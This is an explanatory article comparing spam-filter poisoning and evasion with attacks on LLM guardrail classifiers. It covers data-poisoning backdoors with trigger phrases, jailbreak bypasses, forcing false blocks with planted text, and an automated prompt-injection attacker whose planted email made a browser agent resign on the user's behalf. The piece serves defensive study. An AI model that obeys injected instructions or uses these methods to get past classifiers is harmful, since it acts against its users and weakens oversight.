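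The defence caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, each attack message made the filter recognise at least 6.8 fewer of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in the test, while no ordinary spam message reduced that number by more than 4.4. A threshold between those figures separates the two groups. An attacker could presumably spread the dictionary over many shorter messages that each do less damage, but the researchers did not test this.

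The defence failed completely against the focused attack. The attack targets an email that hasn't arrived yet, so a test on old mail can't reveal the damage. Any check that compares a new filter with an old one on stored examples has the same problem.

Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's two thresholds after each round of training. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike, so higher thresholds might still separate them. With the reset thresholds, the filter stopped labelling legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set.

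### Whether poisoning was practical

Two years earlier, Graham-Cumming had reviewed the evidence and concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable". He also tried an attack of his own with the opposite aim to the dictionary attack. It was meant to make spam look innocent by diluting the evidence against it.

Many filters judge a word partly by the share of spam that contains it. If "viagra" appears in 10% of spam and the spammer doubles the number of spam messages without using the word again, its share falls to 5%. Graham-Cumming therefore sent the filter messages whose bodies contained a single meaningless word of eight random letters. The filter classified each of them as spam and then trained on it as spam. He added up to 100 of these fillers for every real spam message in his test, 341,700 in all. The filter's catch rate fell from 99.8% to about 97%, and 101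 of the 3,417 real spam messages got through, or one for about every 3,400 fillers. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail.

Diluting the evidence takes many messages because each filler message only slightly changes the totals, whereas a single dictionary message changes the counts of 90,000 words. This explains much of the disagreement between Graham-Cumming and Nelson and colleagues. Making a filter block good mail took far fewer messages than making it accept spam, but most spammers wanted to get spam delivered. Dilution was also easy to stop, either by deleting rarely seen words from the filter's records or by not letting the filter learn from its own verdicts.

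An attacker can still poison a filter that learns from its users' corrections. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, exploited the way the filter POPFile counted every repetition of a word. They added a different common word ("thanks", "next" or "end") 1,000 times to each of three spam messages, and POPFile delivered all three. When they marked the messages as spam to correct it, POPFile added 1,000 spam sightings to each word's record. It then blocked a friendly email from a colleague that contained those words, though it had accepted the same email before. They had picked the words to match that email, but a spammer sending hundreds of messages could hit on such words by chance. Capping the number of times a word counts in each message would fix the problem.

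### False votes in live webmail

All of these attacks took place in researchers' tests. Real spammers used a simpler attack, which was to vote on whether messages were spam. Large webmail providers let users mark messages as "spam" or "not spam" and train their filters on these reports. *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 paper on Gmail by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, says that Google's system relied heavily on them.

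The votes were also scarce, because many users seldom reported anything and few looked in their spam folders for legitimate mail. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam reported it, a filter that treated every unreported message as legitimate would learn that most of it was legitimate. Taylor and colleagues used several rules of thumb to choose training examples that avoided this. Scarcity also helps an attacker, because a few thousand false votes have more effect when honest users cast few.

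*Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009), a paper by researchers at Yahoo and elsewhere, describes how anyone could open an account and use it to vote for their own spam. To limit the damage, the researchers added together two sets of word weights, one shared by everybody and one specific to each user, so that a user's unusual votes would mostly affect that user's own filter. On 3.2 million real emails, this left 30% less spam in people's inboxes than the shared weights alone. The researchers then simulated malicious users by assigning random labels to the emails of 20% or 40% of the users in a public collection. Both kinds of filter got worse, but the combined one did better than the shared one as long as it had enough memory. This is only a rough test, because a spammer who votes for particular messages may do more damage to the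 shared weights than one who votes at random.

By 2011, researchers had evidence of the attack in live use. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using networks of hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the computers that sent it keep sending for longer. The researchers' method found 1.1 million accounts that had probably taken part, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

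In Google's own account, *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's classifier. Google saw at least four large campaigns of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how much spam the campaigns got delivered, if any, so they are better evidence that spammers thought poisoning was worth trying than that it worked.

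He recommends three precautions. The provider should limit how much of the training data any small group of users can supply. It should run each new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and look for unexpected differences. It should also keep a fixed set of attacks and normal messages that every new classifier must label correctly before release. These precautions make mass voting much less useful to attackers, although a narrow change in what the filter blocks could still get past all three.

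### Where guardrails get their labels

To poison a guardrail in the same way, an outsider would have to get text or labels into its training data. Anthropic's published accounts suggest that this is difficult, because a language model writes most of the examples. In the original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, the process starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. It might forbid explaining how to purify a restricted chemical but permit explaining school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes requests about each topic, followed by harmless and harmful answers. Anthropic also included ordinary harmless requests, which it collected from contractors rather than customers.

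Nobody can change these labels by voting. When Anthropic wanted its classifier to block fewer harmless biology questions, it rewrote the constitution with advice from internal and outside experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. An outsider might influence the advice, but would have to persuade people who can compare that advice with other experts' views.

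Red-teaming gives outsiders more direct access to the training data. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe only on attacks by participants whose conversations had never been used to train a classifier, which implies that other participants' conversations had been. These participants are in much the same position as Nelson and colleagues' attacker, because they choose the text and the company correctly labels it as an attack. If many of them disguised their requests as hospital records, a classifier trained on those attacks might become more likely to flag hospital records in general. Anthropic could prevent this by generating harmless examples in the same format, but only if it noticed the pattern.

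A good-faith report from outside can also shift a classifier. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as routine defensive work that less capable models could also do. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during everyday coding. The report was accurate, so this wasn't poisoning, but an attacker could try to make a company block more legitimate work by submitting bypasses that resemble ordinary programming as closely as possible.

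Users' complaints are the closest equivalent of "not spam" votes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* invites people to report harmless requests that the classifiers blocked, and says these reports help narrow the safeguards. Customers who use the model through their own software can complain to the support team. Anthropic doesn't say whether any complaint becomes a training label. If employees read complaints and use them to revise the constitution, a flood of false ones would mainly waste their time. If complaints went straight into the training data, attackers could run campaigns like those against Gmail. Appeals against account bans give attackers even less influence, because a reviewer decides each one and rejects nearly all of them.

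Flagged traffic is another possible source of labels. In early 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed training data closer to real traffic as a future improvement, so they probably trained their classifiers on little real traffic. A guardrail trained on its own outputs would have the same weakness as Graham-Cumming's test filter. Cunningham and colleagues also trained their probe on a larger classifier's scores, so any error planted in that classifier could pass to the probe.

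These details all describe one company, and others may depend more on user reports. The accounts of guardrails discussed so far include no case of anyone poisoning a classifier in live use. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a well-made attack could go unnoticed and companies keep parts of their training methods secret.

### Who can report a miss

A company that relies on synthetic examples learns less about the attacks its classifier misses. People who receive spam are annoyed by it and can report it with one click, but when a jailbreak gets through, the only person in the conversation is the one who wanted the answer, and they have good reason not to report it.

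Reports of misses therefore have to come from people paid to find them, from outside researchers, or from the company's own monitoring. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit bypasses of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The programme produces far fewer labels than a mail provider gets from its users, but each submission comes with a working example that the company can check, so fake reports would be easy to reject.

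The victim of a prompt injection is the user, who would often want to report it, as recipients of spam do. But an injection is harder to notice than spam in an inbox, because an assistant that has followed a planted instruction may still return a normal-looking summary.

### What a few hundred poisoned documents can do

An attacker might also poison the language model on which a company builds its guardrail. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where anybody can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples however much text the model is trained on. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount for a large model. Anthropic,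 the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work.

The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text.

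The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect them.

This differs from the dictionary attack, where the share of poison matters. If SpamBayes had learned from 10 million messages instead of 10,000, with the same mix of words, the attacker would have needed about 100,000 messages to do the same damage. A likely reason is that the dictionary attack has to outweigh clean examples of the same words, and a rare trigger phrase has none. Similarly, if an invented word appeared only in mail labelled legitimate, SpamBayes would give it a raw score of 0 however much other mail the filter had learned from.

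Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a finished model on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused harmful requests that had no trigger or only a similar phrase, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The result was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

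None of these models was a guardrail classifier. Many guardrails begin as language models, so a backdoor from web text could in principle carry over, but it would have to survive the training that turns the model into a classifier. The researchers didn't test whether their backdoors survive that training or realistic safety training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors. An attacker would also need a backdoor that does something more useful than produce gibberish, such as making the classifier label anything containing the trigger as harmless. More complex behaviour may take more poisoned documents.

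The fine-tuning result is closer to the way companies build guardrails. It suggests that a large training set would give little protection against somebody who could insert a modest number of false labels. In Anthropic's published method, the most likely attacker is a contractor who is hired to write harmless examples and slips in some harmful ones containing a secret phrase. Souly and colleagues also mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route, but note that its feasibility is less well studied. Running an existing classifier over the contractors' examples would catch many of the harmful ones, since the collection should contain no harmful requests.

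### Forcing a false alarm

An attacker can make a guardrail block legitimate work without poisoning its training data. A spam filter scores each email separately, so a spammer's email can't block a colleague's email unless the filter learns something false from it. A guardrail often examines a user's request together with everything the model reads to answer it. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 that its checks cover files, web search results, connected services and the model's memory, so "a block can be triggered by content you didn't type".

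If an analyst asks an assistant to compare ten suppliers, and one supplier's web page contains a hidden paragraph about growing a dangerous virus, the classifier may block the whole comparison, although the analyst asked nothing about biology. Someone writing malware could similarly fill its comments with forbidden text so that security staff can't get an AI model to analyse it. In both cases, the classifier would be right to detect the text but wrong to treat it as part of the user's request.

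Blocks of this kind already happen by accident. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* warns that encoded data can trigger them, including git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of code. In *Request blocked by Anthropic*, a forum thread for the coding tool Cursor, a reply explains that the filter checks the entire chat and codebase, so even harmless messages can lead to a block. The guardrail accounts discussed so far don't document a deliberate attack, but one would require no special access and no knowledge of the classifier's training, so it is a more realistic prospect than a dictionary attack was for spam.

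The harm depends on what happens after the block. In Anthropic's own apps, the request normally falls back to a less capable Claude Opus model, and the conversation stays on that model unless the user switches back. Switching back may not help while the offending text remains in the conversation. Software that uses the model directly has no fallback unless its developer set one up, so a planted paragraph could halt an automated process. Anthropic also charges the user for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, including those its biology classifier stops, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

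Planted text could also make an innocent customer look like an attacker if the company counts flags by account. Drawing on Google's experience with fake likes and reviews, Bursztein warns against assuming that the owner of the content is responsible for the abuse around it. A company could reduce the problem by recording which document set off the classifier, removing that document and trying the request again. This would be safe only if the classifier also checked the remaining material as a whole, since a jailbreaker can split a harmful request between a file and a message.

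## Retraining faster than attackers adapt

Retraining a filter on new mail can teach it something false, but without retraining, spammers have unlimited time to find a way past it. Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only remedy that worked against their good-word attacks. The attacks had cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%, and retraining reduced that loss to nearly zero.

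### How retraining beat the good-word attack

Lowd and Meek split 10,000 recent emails in half. In the first half, they padded the spam with words that their simulated spammer had found by testing the filter, and left the legitimate mail unchanged. They then added all 5,000 messages to the filter's original 500,000 training examples. Because the new messages were only about 1% of the total, they gave them more weight by including multiple copies of each, trying up to 100 and keeping the number that worked best. They tested the retrained filters on the second half of the mail, with and without padding.

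The table shows how the amount of blocked spam changed, compared with the original filter when nobody was attacking it.

| Filter and source of the added words | Padded spam, before retraining | Padded spam, after retraining | Ordinary spam, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, quick search | −62.5% | +0.02% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes, thorough search | −87.2% | +1.4% | +1.4% |
| Maximum entropy, quick search | −99.8% | +0.3% | +0.6% |
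| Maximum entropy, thorough search | −99.9% | −0.15% | +0.9% |

Retraining works because a word's weight depends on what spammers send. Suppose "meeting" appears in 1% of legitimate mail and 0.1% of spam. Its weight in a naive Bayes filter is

$$\ln\frac{0.001}{0.01} = -2.3$$

If spammers then add the word to so many messages that it appears in 2% of spam, its weight after retraining is $\ln(0.02/0.01) = +0.7$, so the filter now counts the word as evidence of spam rather than against it. The maximum entropy filter had been much easier to beat than naive Bayes but recovered just as well, so Lowd and Meek concluded that it depends more on frequent retraining.

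Lowd and Meek called the experiment preliminary, and its conditions favoured the filter. They had thousands of correctly labelled messages because some Hotmail users had volunteered to sort their mail. They also describe no new search for good words by the simulated spammer after retraining, although a quick search takes only a few thousand test messages. They wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

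A simple model shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose an attacker takes $A$ days to find a new attack, and the defender then takes $D$ days to notice it and release a retrained filter. If they take turns, the attacker has a working attack for a fraction

$$\frac{D}{A + D}$$

of the time. With a one-day search and a filter that takes a week to catch up, that is 88%. With a week-long search and a filter that catches up in a day, it is 12.5%. The model is generous to the defender, since a spammer can start looking for the next word list while the current one still works. Very fast retraining also leaves less time to check the new examples for poisoning.

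### Reacting to attacks and simulating them

Spam filters would have needed retraining even if spammers had never adapted to them. Fawcett estimated how a mailbox might have changed during 2002 by combining one person's record of incoming spam with Fawcett's own saved mail. In this estimate, the weekly share of spam ranged from about 67% to 99%, though the real share was probably lower because people don't save every legitimate message. That range moves the first term in the naive Bayes formula from 0.7 to 4.6, so a filter that assumed a fixed share could have scored every message in a given week several points too high or too low.

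The words in spam changed as well. "Nigeria" and "assistance" were of little use to a filter until criminals began asking strangers to help them move money out of a Nigerian bank. In April 2003, many spam emails advertised playing cards with pictures of Iraq's most wanted men. The campaign soon faded, and few of its distinctive words remained useful for recognising spam. Retraining handles such changes fairly well, because the sellers chose their words to describe the cards rather than to evade filters.

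Spammers' deliberate changes were harder to follow, since a spammer looks for messages that the current filter gets wrong. Fawcett thought spammers would eventually get around any new filtering technique. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes the result as a reactive arms race. A spammer learns that a filter blocks "cheap" and writes "che4p" instead. Users receive the new spam until the filter's designer collects it and retrains the filter to treat "che4p" as a sign of spam. The spammer then tries something else.

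In the proactive version, before releasing the filter, the designer decides what an attacker would want, know and be able to change, simulates the best attack under those assumptions, improves the filter and repeats the process. Biggio and colleagues argue that this slows the race because real attackers then need more time and skill to find a weakness. Simulation doesn't protect against attacks the designer didn't anticipate.

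The simulated attacker also has to do more than barely evade the classifier. Lowering the threshold slightly can stop a spam message that only just gets through, so Biggio and colleagues simulate attackers who try to make the classifier as confident as possible that a malicious example is legitimate. Lowd and Meek's spammer instead stopped adding words as soon as a message got through, which gave the retrained filter less to learn from but also left the message close to the threshold.

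Biggio and colleagues mention that, in some abstract models, a defender who only reacts can do about as well as one who plans ahead. That is plausible for spam, where each miss wastes a few seconds of a user's time. Only reacting is much less attractive when one miss could do serious harm.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its "agent mode" can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle for finding prompt injections that work on the agent before outsiders find them.

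OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. The model tries many approaches, and training strengthens the ones that succeed. Before settling on an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacking model can then revise the draft and try again several times.

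This record is far more useful than the yes-or-no verdicts that Lowd and Meek's spammer had. If the agent's reasoning shows that it ignored an instruction because the sender was a stranger, the attacker can write the next draft as if it came from a colleague. An outsider would see only that the first attempt had failed, because OpenAI doesn't show these records to outsiders. OpenAI expects this access to give its own attacker a lasting advantage.

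In one attack the system found, a malicious email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for help with an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instruction and resigned on the user's behalf. Other attacks unfolded over tens or even hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

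OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks of this kind, concentrating on those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025. This cycle retrains the agent itself, whereas Lowd and Meek retrained a separate filter. OpenAI also uses the results to improve its monitoring and the agent's safety instructions, and it can feed attacks from live use into the same system.

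It's unclear how much this helped. The updated agent noticed the resignation attack and warned the user, but an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. OpenAI doesn't expect anyone to solve prompt injection completely, and compares it to scams against people. It also points out that its attacker will improve as language models do. Outsiders can use better models too, but they don't have the reasoning records.

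### Learning from one example of a jailbreak

A guardrail developer that misses a new jailbreak in its own tests has to react to it, and rarely has thousands of labelled examples of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested in *Rapid Response* whether one example could be enough.

The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model summarised the strategy behind each example and made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write imitations with different harmful goals. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a small language model that checks requests, on the imitations and on harmless prompts.

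Averaged over three protected models, this cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. Peng and colleagues also tested variants that the guard had not trained on, such as requests in Morse code after it had trained on Caesar ciphers and number codes. Across these variants, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15.

When the researchers trained the guard only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12% of the time on average. With all the imitations, the average fell to about 1.3%. A language model can therefore partly replace the large supply of reported spam that a mail provider gets from its users.

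Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules from the same examples. With one example per strategy, the rules cut the success of the original attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect against variants than the retrained guard did. Stored fingerprints of spam images were also less effective against variants.

Retraining made the guard block slightly more harmless requests. The increase was small partly because Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on ordinary chatbot conversations like those in the test, so it also learned from the harmless examples. A company that had already trained its guardrail on such conversations might see more false positives for the same protection.

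Outside the laboratory, someone has to notice a jailbreak before the company can retrain against it. Peng and colleagues assumed that a company could recognise a harmful answer after sending it, though not in time to stop it. Anthropic's nightly self-assessments could identify such answers. The company must also release the update before many people use the jailbreak, and each success in the meantime must do little damage. That last requirement is reasonable for crude scams or offensive text, but a single detailed answer about a biological weapon might be all the person asking needs. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the retraining works might design jailbreaks that exploit it.

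### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented replacement of a guardrail classifier after a reported bypass took place in June 2026, though under unusual pressure. Anthropic gives the following dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| June 12 | The US government applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspends them |
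| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' method for getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Its order required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. If Anthropic's tests are right, the response was out of proportion to what the bypass achieved. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, but every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

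Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, repeats the block rate of over 99% for the reported technique, and Anthropic adds that the few remaining answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't report a rate for variations on the technique. Even a 99% block rate may not stop somebody who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

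$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

But nearly all of those attempts would trigger a flag, so this works only if the attacker can avoid a ban or keep opening accounts.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgement covered both the old and the new versions, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved the safeguards.

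Anthropic admits that the improvement came with more false positives during routine coding, but doesn't say how many more. This is partly because Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a minor jailbreak may unlock only something that was unlikely to do damage anyway. Fable 5 already had a larger margin than any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic considers the reported bypass to have reached only borderline behaviour. To block that behaviour too, the company had to block more ordinary programming requests that look similar.

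Anthropic had the new classifier by June 30 at the latest, 18 days after the suspension. It spent some of that time in discussions with the government, so the training itself may have been much quicker. Still, 18 days would have been slow if the model had remained available. Participants in Anthropic's earlier bounty programmes typically needed about 30 to 100 hours to find a strong jailbreak, or roughly 4 to 17 days for one person working full-time. In the simple model above, an attacker working at that pace would have a working jailbreak for between half and four-fifths of the time. Those participants were attacking different classifiers, so this estimate is rough.

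The suspension meant Anthropic didn't have to work faster than attackers, since nobody could use the bypass while Anthropic worked on it. Mail providers could seldom suspend their service, because people expect their email to arrive. In 2002, however, newly connected and badly protected servers in Asia began relaying huge amounts of spam, and Fawcett notes that a few internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain Asian countries. Like Anthropic's customers, many people who had done nothing wrong lost a service they relied on.

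Anthropic has since proposed a common way for AI companies to judge how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. It would score how much extra ability the jailbreak gives the user, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. The last two affect how long a company has to respond. Anthropic also promised to start preliminary fixes immediately in the most severe cases and to have a team watching for reports around the clock. It expects people to find more jailbreaks, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

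### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

A company can test whether a retrained guardrail is better by running it on a stored collection of attacks, but the score is an average, and an attacker needs only one attack that works. Suppose the collection contains 100 types of jailbreak in equal numbers and the guardrail blocks all but one type, for a score of 99%. Someone who discovers the remaining type can use it every time without being blocked.

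In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten published jailbreak methods against six filters, using 417 harmful requests. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one of the filters. Earlier studies had often tested jailbreaks on language models with no filter, so they probably overstated the danger to products that have one.

However, "at least one filter" is an easy standard to meet. PromptGuard caught nearly all the attacks, but it also flagged essentially all 417 harmless requests that Xin and colleagues used for comparison. OpenAI's o3 model, acting as a filter, was much more discriminating but still flagged 14% of them. The harmless requests were difficult cases because each closely matched a harmful one. For example, a request for a history of bomb technology accompanied a request for bomb-making instructions. False positive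 rates on everyday requests would be lower.

Llama Guard was the most accurate filter on plain requests, with a false positive rate of 6%. But when the target was GPT-4 Turbo, it missed 21% of the prompts from CodeChameleon, a method that encrypts the request and supplies code for decrypting it. Most of the ten methods had not been built to get past a separate filter, and Xin and colleagues couldn't run the large number of queries that a sustained attack would require. According to a summary in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), attackers who were allowed to adapt to a defence have beaten most of the published defences tested.

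A fixed test can also hide differences between retraining methods. Chen and colleagues, at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a system that generates malicious prompts, keeps those that ProtectAI's detector labels harmless, and bases the next batch on them. In the most aggressive version, which also reworded the prompts, the detector's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 37.0% after one round and to 31.8% after ten.

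The researchers then retrained the detector on the generated prompts and tested it on examples they had set aside at the start. Its accuracy rose from 82.1% to 94.2%. Retraining on much easier prompts, which had reduced the original detector's accuracy only to 66%, raised the test score to 94.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the harder prompts produce more durable protection, which may be true, but the two scores are practically the same. A better comparison would be to run the attack generator again on each retrained detector and count how many new prompts get through.

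### Whether retraining closes a whole family of attacks

For a filter that counts words, retraining on a reported disguise may close very little. There are five gaps between the letters of "viagra". If a spammer can leave each gap empty or fill it with one of ten punctuation marks, the number of disguised spellings is

$$11^5 - 1 = 161{,}050$$

A filter that learns only from reported spam has to learn each variant of a word disguised with punctuation separately. If it deletes punctuation before reading the message, it can recognise all the variants at once. Changing what the filter measures helps the designer much more than adding examples. Biggio and colleagues list both new features and retraining as ways a designer can respond.

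A guardrail built on a language model generalises better, as the test with Morse code showed. It can learn to recognise that somebody is hiding a request in a code, rather than memorise the particular code. Retraining can therefore block the reported technique and many similar ones. But Peng and colleagues chose their variants themselves, mostly by combining or adjusting known tricks. The protection would probably be weaker against an attacker who chose something further from the original.

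To catch some families of attacks, developers have to redesign the classifier. Anthropic's first output classifier never received the prompt, so training it on more examples of coded answers would have done little. Anthropic therefore replaced it with the exchange classifier.

A company can also block the kind of help that a jailbreak produced, however the user asks for it. Anthropic says Fable 5's new classifier targets the behaviour in Amazon's report, so it may stop differently worded requests for the same help. This approach covers more variants of the jailbreak but also blocks more people with a legitimate reason to ask, which is consistent with the extra false positives.

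Neither approach stops an attacker from searching again. Retraining would probably make the result of the UK AI Security Institute's $330 search useless, but the same program could start a new search against the new classifier. To gain a lasting advantage, a company would have to retrain faster than such a search can finish, or make each search require more accounts than the attacker can get.

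## False positives and the fatigue of users and defenders

Retraining a classifier to block one more attack often makes it block more harmless text too, and these errors wear people down. Users may stop trusting the classifier or stop using it. Reviewers may see so many false alarms that they stop checking flagged text carefully. Maintainers have to keep correcting the classifier for as long as it is in use. Fatigue in all three groups helps attackers, who don't have to do anything to cause it.

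### The price of a lost email

Designers of spam filters had to decide how much worse it was to lose a legitimate message than to deliver a spam message. Suppose one lost message does as much harm as $\lambda$ delivered spam messages, and a message has a probability $p$ of being spam. Blocking it costs $(1-p)\lambda$ on average and delivering it costs $p$, so the filter should block it only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

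The threshold is 0.5 if losing a legitimate message is as bad as letting a spam message through, 0.91 if it is 10 times as bad, and 0.99 if it is 100 times as bad. By this formula, the 0.999 threshold that Sahami and colleagues used implies that losing a legitimate message is 999 times as bad.

Fawcett found little agreement on how many times worse a false positive is than a missed spam. One group of researchers tested ratios of 1, 10 and 100. Paul Graham counted every word in his legitimate mail twice, which Fawcett treats as a ratio of 2, although Graham's threshold of 0.9 alone implies a ratio of 9. The organisers of a 2003 data-mining contest allowed at most 1% false positives and gave no reason for that limit. Researchers chose all of these numbers, and nobody had measured the harm.

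Ken Schneider, the chief technology officer of the filtering company Brightmail, argued that losing even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because users start checking their spam folders. Suppose someone gets 100 spam messages a day and spends two seconds deleting each one. A filter they trust completely saves them over three minutes a day. If they skim the spam folder at one second per message, they lose half of that saving.

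Users have to spend time checking messages marked "unsure" even if the filter makes no mistakes. Nelson and colleagues' poisoned filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", so its user would have had to sort spam by hand. It is much less clear how many people abandoned a filter because of mistakes or "unsure" verdicts. Schneider's argument is an experienced developer's opinion, and Fawcett cites no count of users who gave up.

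### Why most alarms can be false

Guardrails have a different problem, because real attacks are probably a tiny share of their traffic. In the hypothetical example below, a guardrail and a spam filter have the same error rates, but half of the email is spam and only ten of one million exchanges with the language model are attacks.

| | Guardrail | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
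| Actual attacks or spam | 10 | 500,000 |
| Caught (90%) | 9 | 450,000 |
| Harmless items flagged (0.05%) | 500 | 250 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.8% | 99.9% |

The guardrail raises about 509 flags, and fewer than 2% of them are correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could flag only about nine harmless exchanges in a million.

Users stop checking the spam folder because almost everything in it is spam, so they miss the occasional real message. Guardrail alerts, by contrast, are almost all false alarms, so a reviewer would learn to expect one and might dismiss the nine real attacks. Reviewing every alert would also take about 25 hours at three minutes each.

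A company can reduce this work by sending flags to a second classifier instead of a person. Anthropic's cascades have to do this because their first stages flag between 5% and 10% of all traffic. The company can also review accounts instead of single exchanges, but some innocent customers may still collect several flags because false alarms are not independent. A virologist who asks about viruses every day may set off the classifier repeatedly with the same harmless work. If false alarms were independent, an innocent customer with 100 exchanges would have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of collecting three flags.

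There is little published evidence on how overloaded reviewers are. Banned users sent Anthropic 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, or about 280 a day, but appeals are only part of the work. The accounts of guardrails discussed so far don't report how many alerts each reviewer handles or how accuracy changes as alerts pile up.

### Refusals in live traffic

False positive rates have fallen a long way in at least one system. Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues write that both increases made the system less practical to deploy. Its successor flagged 0.05% of traffic during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added only about 1% to computing costs. Per million exchanges, refusals fell from about 3,800 additional ones to 500.

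A higher threshold alone can't explain this, because the newer system was also harder to break in red-teaming. The comparison is still approximate. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scored real traffic without blocking anything. That figure includes any attacks it correctly flagged. Anthropic's customers may also have been asking different questions by then.

An average of 0.05% can hide a much higher rate for some users. If all the flags fell on 1% of users, and those users were as active as everyone else, 5% of their exchanges would be blocked. These classifiers covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the false positives probably fell mostly on people working in related fields.

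### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic accepted many more false positives on purpose. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal" and said that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of exchanges, because a session can contain many exchanges. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one in a session of 100 exchanges would be

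$$1 - 0.9995^{100} \approx 4.9\%$$

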